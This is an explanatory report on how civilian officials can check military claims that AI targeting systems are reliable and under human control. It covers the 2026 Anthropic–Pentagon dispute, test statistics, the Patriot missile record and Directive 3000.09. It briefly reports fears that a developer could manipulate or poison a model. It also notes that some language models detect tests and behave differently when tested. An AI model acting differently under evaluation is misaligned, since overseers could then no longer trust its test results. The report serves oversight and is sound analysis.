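The Pentagon's main argument was about who decides. Hegseth wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, added a security argument, writing that the department would be operating a "black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain hidden biases or let the company interfere during a war. He also said that Anthropic had wanted the department to call for permission before making any exception to the company's limits, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned a military use of Claude. Amodei had already told the department that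 the company didn't object to that use.

Hegseth had a good point about authority. Voters can't remove Amodei, and a company that limits lawful military uses is making a choice that normally belongs to elected officials. But Anthropic isn't in the chain of command. A company can refuse to sell something, and the Pentagon can buy from someone else.

The two limits also rest on different kinds of judgment. Whether Claude can reliably select targets is mostly a question about performance, and Anthropic has unusually good evidence about that. How much surveillance a democracy should allow is a political question, which Anthropic has no special authority to answer. An official could reasonably give the company's warning about weapons a lot of weight and still think Congress should set the rules on surveillance.

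Other vendors may have stayed silent because they had better models, looser standards or less interest in the question, so their silence doesn't show that their models are ready for autonomous warfare. Anthropic warned a customer that its own product wasn't good enough for a job, which suppliers rarely do. Civilians usually struggle to get this kind of information. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told the California court that punishing Anthropic would discourage professional debate about the risks of these systems.

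Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27, 2026. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and that the designation did not meet the terms of the law Hegseth had used. Michael's claim that Anthropic could interfere mid-operation had also failed, because the company had no access to deployed models. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version.

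Under Pentagon regulations, the under secretary for intelligence should have provided the risk assessment. Michael wrote it instead, while also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. So a senior civilian technology official who was already involved in the matter gave the secretary a mistaken account of a system that the department itself tests. Civilians can be poor sources of technical advice for the same reasons officers can.

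On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington disagreed with Lin about the danger and upheld, by two votes to one, a separate designation made under another law (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security work. The fear has some basis, because testers can miss behavior that appears only in situations they never tried.

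At the hearing in May, Katsas had called the model unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao had called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so civilians who worry about what they can't see inside Claude should worry about its replacement too. Unpredictability also supports Anthropic's original argument against using such a model for autonomous killing.

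Thayer (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, defends the Pentagon on narrower grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that commanders face too much uncertainty when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That argument would justify ending the contract, but it is harder to see how it would justify Hegseth's order that no military contractor do any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded that the order had no basis in statute.

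For now the Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defense work. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

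### Honest ignorance

An officer who wrongly calls a system ready may be shirking or may not know that it isn't ready. In the monitoring game, a high enough expected penalty deters an officer from hiding a known flaw. But a penalty can't make officers report a flaw they don't know about, such as a high false-alert rate that nobody has measured.

Suppose, for illustration, that civilians think a system has a 50 percent chance of being ready, and the colonel knows no more than they do. The colonel's opinion gives them no new information, whatever the punishment for being wrong, so the chance remains 50 percent. A test would give them new information if 90 percent of ready systems passed it and only 20 percent of the others did. Out of 200 such systems, 100 would be ready, and 90 of those would pass, along with 20 that aren't ready. A system that passes therefore has about an 82 percent chance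 of being ready (90 out of 110), and one that fails has about an 11 percent chance (10 out of 90).

GAO's workforce finding shows the same thing. In 2023, no amount of pressure from Congress could have revealed how many AI specialists the Pentagon had, because the department had not finished identifying which jobs were AI jobs. That ignorance became harder to excuse once GAO had explained how to fix it and the department had agreed to do so. The department's silence the following year might have reflected a lack of money, a lack of interest, or a wish to avoid further questions.

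If civilians punish officers only for concealing flaws they know about, an officer who suspects a flaw is safer not looking for it. Civilians can avoid this by ordering a particular test and holding the officer responsible for running it, because it is much easier to check whether a test took place than to establish what an officer believed.

The assistant secretary can often find out which problem they face by asking how the colonel knows that the software is ready. A colonel who has raw results can hand them over, and a refusal is a reason for suspicion. A colonel who has only the contractor's summary can pass the question to the contractor, whose engineers may not know the answer either. Even developers can't fully predict how their model will behave, and large language models like Claude sometimes act in ways their developers didn't intend. Developers' knowledge also goes out of date.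 Anthropic can't update a Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a new one to replace it, so Amodei's warning about the models of early 2026 doesn't settle whether a later one could do the job.

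## How can a civilian check a claim that an AI system is reliable?

If the colonel has raw results and hands them over, the assistant secretary can check part of the reliability claim with arithmetic alone. The rest depends on how closely the trials resembled the fighting the Army expects, which no formula can determine.

### How many trials are enough?

The colonel's 94 percent success rate means little without the number of trials. If the software was right in 47 of 50 trials, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 83 to 99 percent. If it was right in 940 of 1,000, the range shrinks to roughly 92 to 95 percent.

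An unreliable system can still get a perfect test score. If a system fails once in every 100 uses on average, it has a 99 percent chance of passing any one trial. Its chance of passing 100 independent trials in a row is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37 percent. *Pocket Stats, part 3*, a short guide to pass-fail testing from Process Excellence Network, calculates that catching a 1 percent failure rate with 95 percent confidence takes 299 trials, rather than the 100 that common sense suggests.

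Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high a failure rate could be when a test has produced no failures. After *n* trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher than that, *n* trials in a row without a failure would happen less than 5 percent of the time. So if a briefing reports 30 trials without a failure, a civilian can rule out only failure rates above about 10 percent.

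| Reliability claimed | Failure-free trials needed for 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 90 percent | 29 |
| 95 percent | 59 |
| 99 percent | 299 |
| 99.9 percent | 2,995 |

The 95 percent level is only a convention. An official buying software to sort maintenance requests might accept less, and one approving a weapon that fires by itself might want more.

A single failure raises the number of trials needed to show 99 percent reliability from 299 to 473. An officer who reclassifies one failed run as equipment trouble saves the program 174 trials, which is a strong temptation even for an honest person with a plausible excuse. Selective reporting can also make a system look more reliable than it is. If five units each ran 100 trials of a system that fails once in 100 uses on average, there is about a 90 percent chance that at least one unit would record no failures, and the program could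 show the assistant secretary only that unit's results.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. A thousand frames of one truck on one afternoon are closer to a single trial than to a thousand. This matters a lot for image software, because a computer can score 10,000 stored pictures overnight and produce a very large *n* even if few of the pictures are independent. For missiles the problem is a small *n*, since few armies can afford to fire 299 of them to check a reliability claim.

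Officials have some reason to start out skeptical. IDA, a research institute that works for the Defense Department, reported that only about half of the systems under the department's oversight met their reliability requirements in a 2015 assessment. That result covers older kinds of equipment and doesn't give the odds for an AI system in 2026. But the causes IDA listed, including unrealistic requirements, too little time for early testing, and disagreement over how to score failures, would apply to software too.

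### How many alarms are right?

Only about one in seven alerts from the colonel's detector would be correct at the front, because armored vehicles are rare there. Testers describe a detector by its sensitivity, the share of real targets it flags, and its specificity, the share of other objects it ignores.

The base rate, the share of targets among the objects, can matter more than anything the engineers do. The table shows its effect when sensitivity and specificity are both 95 percent.

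| Targets among 10,000 objects | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 | 95 percent |
| 1,000 | 950 | 450 | 68 percent |
| 100 | 95 | 495 | 16 percent |
| 10 | 9 or 10 | about 500 | 2 percent |

With 100 targets, even a detector that never missed one would be right in only 17 percent of its alarms if its false-alarm rate stayed at 5 percent. Cutting that rate to 1 percent instead of improving detection would raise the share to 49 percent. An official who hears that a new version "finds more targets" should therefore ask how the false-alarm rate changed.

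Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. Software that never reported a target would classify 99 percent of these 10,000 objects correctly, because 9,900 of them aren't targets. It would also be useless, since it would miss all 100 that are.

Searches through very large collections have the same problem. Wood and colleagues consider the overall reliability of Clearview AI's facial recognition software unclear. The company has offered the software to Ukraine and says it holds 2 billion images from Russian social media. If such software wrongly matched a face with just one in every million images of other people, a single search of 2 billion images could return about 2,000 wrong matches.

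A system can be worth accepting even if most of its alarms are false. If analysts would otherwise have to look at all 10,000 objects to find 100 targets, software that leaves them 590 alarms to check saves most of the work, though it misses five targets. But if only 16 percent of alarms are right, the system is unacceptable as a weapon that fires without approval. A second check can raise that percentage. If another sensor with the same error rates examined each alarm, and made its mistakes independently, about 78 percent of the alarms that passed both would be right. A second program that learned from the same pictures would probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes, so the colonel would have to show that the two make different mistakes.

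### Why a good score may not carry over

All these calculations assume that the trials are a fair sample of the conditions in which soldiers will use the system. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) explains why this assumption is riskier for AI than for older weapons. AI systems can show what engineers call brittleness, which means that their performance drops quickly outside the conditions of their training data, sometimes because of changes that a person would expect not to matter.

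An AI system trained on broad data may still fail in conditions where it wasn't tested. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine a weapon trained on many kinds of terrain but tested only in temperate parts of Europe. As engineers keep adjusting the system to do better in those trials, it becomes more specialized for Europe and can get worse in the tropics, even though its training covered them. Nobody notices because nobody runs trials there. The example is hypothetical and comes from a paper arguing for regulation, so it shows how the failure could happen but not how often it does.

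An average can hide the same weakness. Suppose a system succeeds in all 285 of its trials in clear weather and in 9 of its 15 trials in snow. Its overall score is 98 percent, but an army fighting in snow would have a system that works 60 percent of the time. The National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) warned that leaving influential factors out of a test's design can make the test ineffective. But testing every combination of factors is expensive. Four kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather, and day and night make 24 combinations, and 299 trials without a failure in each would total 7,176. Testers can run fewer trials if they assume, for instance, that snow has much the same effect by day as by night, but the official should know about that assumption.

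An enemy can make a system fail more often than it did in trials by choosing the conditions. A failure rate of 1 percent applies when situations arise more or less at random. If those failures all involve vehicles under a certain kind of netting, an enemy that finds out will soon put that netting on every vehicle. Ordinary trials can't measure this risk. The closest substitute is to give a separate team time and money to try to defeat the system, though that team may not find the same tricks as the enemy.

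When a developer retrains a model, the old trials describe a version that has been replaced. Repeating them is sensible, provided the developer hasn't trained the new version on the trial images. If it has, a high score may show only that the model has memorized the answers, so testers need to keep some images that the developer never sees.

Some large language models can detect from a task's wording or setup that it is a test, and they may then behave differently than in ordinary use. If so, 299 trials without a failure put an upper limit on the failure rate only in situations that look like tests, and running more of the same trials wouldn't help. Testers can instead build trials from real past tasks, mix them into a unit's routine work, and compare the results with records of normal use. Image software's trial results may also not carry over to ordinary use, even if the software can't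 detect tests. For example, if every tank in the trial footage was on the same firing range, the software may have partly learned to detect the range rather than the tanks.

### The Patriot missile in the 1991 Gulf War

Even combat did little to settle whether Patriot, an American air-defense missile system, worked. Its computer tracked targets and guided interceptors to them. In 1991 the Army used it to defend Israel and Saudi Arabia against Iraqi ballistic missiles, the first use of a missile defense in combat.

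The Army had developed Patriot against aircraft and later modified it to stop short-range missiles. Iraq's missile, a longer-range version of the Soviet Scud, flew faster than the missiles the Army had modified Patriot to stop. It also tended to break apart on the way down, surrounding the warhead with debris that worked rather like a decoy, though Iraq apparently didn't intend this. Colonel David Heebner, who commanded the US Patriot forces in Israel, later told Congress that they had trained for a fastball and met a "knuckle ball". At least 45 percent of the 158 Patriots launched went after debris or false targets, according to the House Committee on Governmental Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* (1992).

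During the war Patriot seemed nearly perfect. On February 15, 1991, President George H. W. Bush told workers at its manufacturer, Raytheon, "Forty-two Scuds engaged, 41 intercepted!" (The Christian Science Monitor, *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed*, 1992). An incoming missile counted as engaged if at least one Patriot was launched at it, whatever the result. Even if Bush's figures had been correct, 41 successes out of 42 would have supported a claim of only about 89 percent reliability at the usual level of confidence.

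The official success rate then fell from 96 percent in March 1991 to 69 percent in May and 59 percent in April 1992, according to *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999), a review that grew out of an American Physical Society panel. The final figure represented 26 successes in 44 engagements. The Army believed that Patriot had destroyed the warhead in 22 of the successes and had diverted or weakened it in the other four.

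The Army had little evidence because Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and US commanders decided against attaching portable ones for fear that they might shut the system down. Crews could see a signal that an interceptor had detonated at about the planned time and place, and the computer recorded this as a probable kill. But the fuse could go off at up to six times the distance at which the blast was likely to destroy a warhead. On the first day Patriots operated in Israel, crews reported hits on missiles that went on to explode on the ground. An AI targeting system could produce equally worthless evidence if, for example, its log marked a target as confirmed whenever an operator accepted the software's suggestion.

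GAO examined the two main documents behind the Army's claim of about 70 percent and testified that they didn't support it (Davis, 1992, *Operation Desert Storm*). One was a spreadsheet that an Army office had compiled from telephone calls to keep its staff up to date. In several cases in the underlying notes, crews reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched. The official responsible for the spreadsheet said he had never meant it as an analysis of performance.

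The other document was a draft laboratory report on damage in Saudi Arabia. It covered only about a third of the engagements there, and treated a warhead as destroyed in the air unless someone had found damage on the ground, even though some units hadn't looked for any. The work relied on one engineer, who spent 24 days in the country and reached each site days or weeks after the impact, often after people had filled in the crater. One photograph of a supposedly disabled warhead showed a fuel tank.

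GAO's auditors found most of this by tracing each statement back to the record that was supposed to support it, which didn't require understanding missile guidance. An official without technical training could ask an assistant to do the same.

The Army dropped the spreadsheet and revised its analysis. In September, GAO's second review, also titled *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), examined the roughly 25 percent of engagements that the Army now considered "high confidence" successes. It found strong evidence of success, such as fragment holes in a recovered Scud, for only about 9 percent of all engagements, or roughly four. The Army's deputy project manager explained that "high confidence" had meant more confidence than in the other cases. GAO concluded that nobody had collected the data needed to establish Patriot's success rate, although people have often quoted the 9 percent as that rate.

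#### The critics and their videos

Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, started the public dispute by arguing that damage in Israel was inconsistent with a 96 percent success rate. He and a colleague, George Lewis, then used television footage of the engagements to measure how far Patriot's explosions appeared from the falling Scuds (*Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot During the 1991 Gulf War*, 1993).

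Peter Zimmerman, a physicist who defended Patriot, objected that television cameras recorded only 30 frames a second. A Scud could travel tens of meters between frames, so a hit could look like a near miss. GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) also found the tapes too unreliable for counting hits or misses. GAO had interviewed experts but had not done its own technical review of the videos.

Postol answered that the typical miss was around 600 meters, far more than a Scud could travel between frames. Sullivan and colleagues examined the method in detail and found the objections to it largely unconvincing. They didn't remeasure the tapes, though, and one of the six had reservations about whether the bright object in the footage was always the warhead.

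The assistant secretary could see that the two sides couldn't both be right without mastering any of this. Lewis and Postol eventually scored up to 29 of the 44 engagements, and counted 28 failures and one unclear case. Even if the unclear case and all 15 engagements they didn't score were successes, Patriot would have had only 16. Two of the videos may duplicate others, which would raise the limit to 18, still well below the 26 successes the Army claimed.

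#### The Army's reply

Major General Jay Garner told Congress that Patriot had been operationally successful in the Gulf War, but that the Army had no scientific proof of this because the system had been used in a war and not on a test range. Robert Stein, a Raytheon manager, pointed out that the coalition had held together and that Israel had stayed out of the war. Those may be good reasons to have sent Patriot, but they don't show that it hit anything, because it could have reassured people even if it missed.

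Stein, Kantelis and Zimmerman (1999) made a better argument in *Response to Science & Global Security Article*. They accepted eight of the 29 cases as failures because of heavy damage on the ground. In most of the others, they argued, Lewis and Postol had relied on ambiguous signs, such as a flash on the ground, which a heavy object can produce by hitting at high speed without any explosive going off. By these rules, they wrote, Patriot could hardly ever have succeeded. They also said that in two apparent misses, searchers had recovered debris that had holes made by Patriot fragments or contained Patriot parts.

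That objection weakens the critics' claim that Patriot destroyed nothing, but it doesn't support the Army's figure of 59 percent. Israel had searched the ground more systematically than the Americans, and its wartime defense minister, Moshe Arens, and chief of staff, Dan Shomron, later said that Patriot had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel. The evidence suggests that the success rate was low, but nobody can state it precisely. A joint study of the videos and the Army's classified records might have narrowed it down. The American Physical Society offered to do one in 1994, but the Pentagon declined, saying that it would add little.

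#### The clock at Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, in a failure nobody disputes, a Patriot battery never fired at a Scud that hit an Army barracks in the area it was guarding at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The Scud killed 28 Americans. GAO's *Patriot Missile Software Problem* (1992) traced the failure to the way the battery's computer kept time. The computer counted tenths of a second and lost a little precision whenever it converted the count for a calculation. The error grew the longer the computer ran. After 100 hours it was about a third of a second, enough to make the radar look 687 meters away from where the Scud was.

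Patriot's designers had expected it to run for a few hours in one place before moving, and trials of that length wouldn't have revealed a serious problem. The Dhahran battery had been on for more than 100 hours. Two weeks before the attack, the Project Office received data from Israeli crews, who did use data recorders, showing a loss of accuracy after eight hours. Army officials assumed that other crews weren't running their systems that long. They changed the software anyway, but the new version reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack.

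### What an official should ask

Stein and colleagues almost completely agreed with the broad lessons that Sullivan and colleagues drew, even though they disagreed about nearly everything else. One was that a weapon's program office and manufacturer shouldn't be the only people to study how it performed. Another was that combat is a continuation of testing, so somebody in the field should have the job of collecting data. An official can turn these lessons, and the arithmetic, into questions for the colonel:

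- What counted as a success? The answer should be a definition that somebody wrote down before the trials. The Army counted a Scud that Patriot had pushed outside the defended area as a success, whereas an Israeli assessment counted any explosion on the ground as a failure, so two honest scorers could disagree about the same missile.
- How many runs were there, and which ones did the testers leave out? A percentage isn't an answer. A list of every run is, including the excluded ones with the reason for each.
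- How often does the system miss a target, how often does it raise a false alarm, and how common are real targets where soldiers will use it? The last number should come from recent footage of the front. The official also needs to know what the false alarms were, since mistaking a shed for a tank is less serious than mistaking a friendly aircraft for a missile, as Patriot crews did in 2003.
- Which conditions did the trials cover, and how did the system do in each? If the colonel can't name any condition that the trials left out, probably nobody has looked for one.
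- Is this the version that the Army tested? If not, the colonel should have results from the same trials on the new version, and from some that its developer hadn't seen.
- Who tried to defeat it? A good answer describes what worked against the system as well as what didn't.
- Apart from the system's own records, what shows that it worked? For the colonel's software this could be a sample of alerts that people checked against other footage or on the ground.
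- Who did the scoring? Nine officials from Patriot's program office and related Army offices assessed its performance with help from Raytheon, which received $520,000 for its analysis. The official should look for a scorer whose career and income don't depend on the result, such as an independent test office.
- What result would have led the Army to reject the system? A threshold that the Army set before the trials is worth much more than one it chose afterward.

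The colonel won't be able to answer all of these, and "we don't know" can be acceptable if it comes with a limit on how soldiers may use the system. The limit has to be specific. Four days before the attack on Dhahran, the Patriot Project Office warned crews that "very long run times" could throw off the radar's aim, but it didn't say how long was too long. Crews could have cleared the error by restarting the system every few hours, and each restart took only 60 to 90 seconds.

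## How can a civilian check a claim that humans stay in charge of an autonomous system?

The colonel may be right that a soldier approves every shot, but the assistant secretary learns very little from that. The soldier has only about five seconds for each alert. The screen may show just a box around a gray shape, without the software's confidence level or the age of the image. Soldiers who reject an alert that turns out to be a tank will have to explain that to a commander, while those who approve one that turns out to be a tractor can blame the software. With so little time, information or freedom to refuse, a soldier is "in the loop" only in the sense that the gun can't fire until someone presses a button.

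Civilians may also hear that the rules guarantee human control. In June 2026 a Pentagon official cited Directive 3000.09 to claim that a human "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The directive doesn't contain that phrase, and it sets out how the department can approve weapons that choose and attack targets with no further human input. The official added that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, but an operator can be held responsible for a bad strike without having been able to prevent it.

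### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's directive, first issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023, classifies weapons by what the operator does. A weapon that can select and engage targets by itself counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can call off an attack. The directive calls such a weapon operator-supervised. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not any tank of a given model.

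Both kinds must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" in using force. The glossary doesn't define this phrase, though it defines "operator", "failure" and "fielding". American diplomats told United Nations talks in 2018 that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that people can exercise judgment without controlling a weapon manually, by deciding when, where and why to use it. This is sensible, since no sailor could aim separately at twenty incoming missiles, but it means hardly any fact about the colonel's gun could prove that it allows too little human judgment.

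Other governments use similar wording. Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Many campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", but an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) finds "meaningful" too vague and contentious, and proposes "mindful" instead. A better adjective wouldn't help the assistant secretary much without a way to check whether a system meets the standard it describes.

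The directive's senior review is more concrete. Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless the weapon is exempt.

| Stage | Who must approve | What they must verify, among other things |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The design allows human judgment, keeps attacks within a set time and area, and accounts for risks to non-targets. Test plans exist. |
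| Before fielding | The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman | Demonstrations have shown that people can exercise judgment. Tests were realistic. Trained operators can understand the controls and switch functions off. |

Two civilians and one military officer sign at each of the two approval stages, supported by a working group that includes lawyers, operational testers and AI staff. An approved weapon needs both approvals again if changes to its algorithms, targets, missions, operating environment or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside the original approval.

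The review has the same weakness as the colonel's briefing, because the service that wants the weapon submits it for approval, runs much of the testing and certifies that its operators have the right training. But the three officials have one advantage over the assistant secretary, because the weapon normally can't go ahead without their signatures.

Four groups of weapons don't need the senior review:

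- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect bases with people in them, or crewed ships and vehicles, from sudden or massed attacks by shooting at objects such as missiles;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect deployed drones and other uncrewed craft in a similar way;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects.

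These weapons still have to meet the directive's general standards on testing, controls and human judgment. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for an urgent military need if one of the reviewing officials asks. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver and doesn't require the department to tell Congress about it.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the service intends to use them, so it can cover a weapon that only doctrine stops from choosing its own targets. Commanders may not use or modify an exempted weapon as an autonomous one without going through the review. An assistant secretary should ask what physically prevents them from doing so. If the only barrier is a menu setting, the limit holds only as long as everyone with access to that menu leaves the setting alone.

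### Has the Pentagon replaced the directive, or used the review?

In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 by September 3, with a review every year after that. Just Security described the update as still pending in late July. As of early December 2026, the department doesn't appear to have published it, so the 2023 version is the latest that outsiders can read. Anyone who hears that a weapon "complies with 3000.09" should ask which version the speaker means.

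The public record of reviews is almost empty. In 2019 the Congressional Research Service found no weapon known to have gone through the senior review (Human Rights Watch, 2023). FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reported that Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the 2023 policy rewrite, confirmed before its release that no part of the department had triggered the full process. At a briefing in January 2023, an official declined to comment on individual weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found the department no more open that October. The department was still "largely unforthcoming" in June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

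There were apparently no reviews for about the first ten years, and outsiders can't tell how many there have been since. In those early years, the services may have had nothing that needed a review, or may have designed their weapons to fit the exemptions. Some may have been deterred from pursuing autonomous weapons. A former official whose office rewrote the directive recalls in War on the Rocks that many people inside the Pentagon believed it prohibited them.

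An official with the right clearance can learn more by asking about the exemptions. Under the directive, the under secretary for acquisition must ensure that Pentagon guidance requires a written record whenever a program decides its weapon is exempt, ideally once before development and once before fielding. If the colonel says the gun didn't need a review, there should be a document explaining why.

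### Why decision-support software escapes the review

The Army could avoid the senior review of the colonel's software in two ways. It could present the software as an information tool that sends its output to a gunner, since the directive applies only to weapon systems. Or it could treat the software and the gun as one semi-autonomous weapon, a category that includes software that finds, identifies and ranks targets, as long as an operator keeps control over which ones to engage. The choice matters because a semi-autonomous weapon has to meet the directive's standards for testing and clear controls, while an information tool doesn't.

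The directive relies on the operator's decision but doesn't specify how long or how carefully the operator must look before making it. The gun would need a senior review if the Army removed the approval button, but not if the Army sped up the alerts until the soldier pressed the button without looking.

In the CSIS paper, Bondar and Mande propose bringing targeting software under the directive, but this wouldn't close the gap. Their proposal covers only software that can act without further human approval, so it leaves out software that waits for a click. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) came closer to the problem when he asked Hegseth in a letter how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire, including friendly fire that begins with a targeting recommendation. He also warned that an enemy might trick hastily fielded systems into causing such accidents, because an ally could then restrict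 American access to its bases. He had received no reply when NOTUS reported on the letter about a week after he sent it.

### How much do people rely on the machine?

On March 23, 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and the Tornado hadn't answered the electronic query that friendly aircraft should respond to. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found in 2004 that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Their communications equipment hadn't arrived, so they couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace, and their training hadn't focused on recognizing false alarms. The board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited.

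A human made that decision, and the crew followed their procedures. Ten days later a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the 2012 directive, describes the incident in *Army of None* (2018). The system showed an incoming ballistic missile that didn't exist, and an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once they were ready. A human was in the loop but hadn't given an order to shoot.

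The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot missile system was largely automatic and that its crews had learned to trust the software. The board recommended giving operators more control.

Experiments can show how common such deference is. Two accidents can't, since nobody counts the occasions when a crew correctly overrules a computer. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) gave people control of a simulated armed drone. Participants saw eight pictures for less than a second each, with symbols marking enemies and civilians. One picture then came back without its symbol, and they had to say whether it showed an enemy or a civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire.

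The robot's advice was random, but participants changed their minds in about two-thirds of the cases where it disagreed with them. Their first answers were right about 70 percent of the time and their final answers only about 50 percent, no better than chance. The researchers had told them that the robot could be wrong, and had shown them pictures of civilians harmed by drone strikes so they would take the task seriously.

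The participants were students and online volunteers, and the task was designed to leave them unsure, so the two-thirds figure is weak evidence about trained gunners. Still, a gunner with five seconds and a blurry image is unsure too. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a larger experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from a human or an AI system. People who knew nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to over-rely on it, and the effect leveled off among people who knew a lot. If soldiers behave the same way, a one-day course on the colonel's software might increase over-reliance, so it is little reassurance to hear that the operators have had AI training.

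### What can civilians measure?

#### Time

The time each person spends on a decision is the easiest thing to record. *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli outlet, reported in 2024 that some Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds on each target that a program called Lavender recommended in Gaza, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military disputed this and said that analysts examined each target independently, a disagreement that time-stamped logs could have settled.

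The total number of attacks can give a misleading idea of how long humans spent reviewing each target. NOTUS reported that Anthropic's Claude helped the US military carry out 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war with Iran. That is one every 86 seconds, but 50 teams working in parallel could each have spent over an hour on every target. The assistant secretary needs to see how long individual reviewers spend on each target, and should check whether they take longer over unclear images than clear ones, because reviewers who spend five seconds on every image probably aren't examining them.

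Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that Congress set a minimum decision time for autonomous lethal attacks. A minimum would stop the worst cases, but even a 30-second wait wouldn't ensure that a bored operator considers the decision.

#### Rejections

The share of recommendations that people reject means little unless the assistant secretary also knows how many were wrong. At the front, 594 of the colonel's 688 alerts would be false. A soldier who rejected 10 percent of them all would still approve at least 525 shots at things that weren't armored vehicles. If the software were nearly always right, a 10 percent rejection rate might be too high.

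Testers can measure how well a soldier catches a system's mistakes by slipping known false alerts into the soldier's normal work during an exercise and counting how many the soldier rejects. The test needs enough planted alerts to give a meaningful result, and the catch rate has to be very high. Given about 590 false alerts and 94 real ones, a soldier who rejected 90 percent of the false alerts and none of the real ones would still approve about 59 wrong targets.

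#### What the operator sees

The directive requires controls that trained operators can readily understand and "transparent feedback on system status", but an operator can understand a display and still lack a fact needed to judge the target. Early in the Iran war, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that its data labeled as a military facility, reportedly because the data was out of date. An officer could study such a target for ten minutes and still approve it if the screen didn't show when somebody last checked the label. Assistant secretaries don't need technical training to sit at the operator's screen and ask what on it would lead them to reject a target.

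#### Stopping

An operator-supervised weapon must let its operator intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Whether the operator can do so depends on how long it takes to notice a mistake and stop the weapon. If noticing takes six seconds and stopping takes two more, a weapon that fires every two seconds will fire about four more times. Testers should measure this delay with ordinary soldiers who don't know when the fault will come, and repeat the test with the radio link jammed. The directive requires a weapon that can't stay within its limits to end the attack or get more input from its operator. Without a link it can't get input, so it has to stop by itself, and someone should have seen it do this in a test.

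These records have to come from the military. OpenAI also supplies AI models to the Pentagon, but its automatic filters couldn't confirm that a human had reviewed a decision to strike, according to a source quoted in Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*. The colonel may sincerely believe that soldiers are exercising judgment, but can't know it if the unit doesn't keep logs. A Senate proposal would put some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents to Congress.

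### When a human check costs lives

Many officers would object that all this care could get people killed. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf. The ship had an automatic gun designed to shoot down incoming missiles, but it was on standby and did not fire, and 37 sailors died. People can also be less accurate than the machine they supervise. A year later the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after reporting that it was descending toward them, even though the ship's computer correctly showed it climbing.

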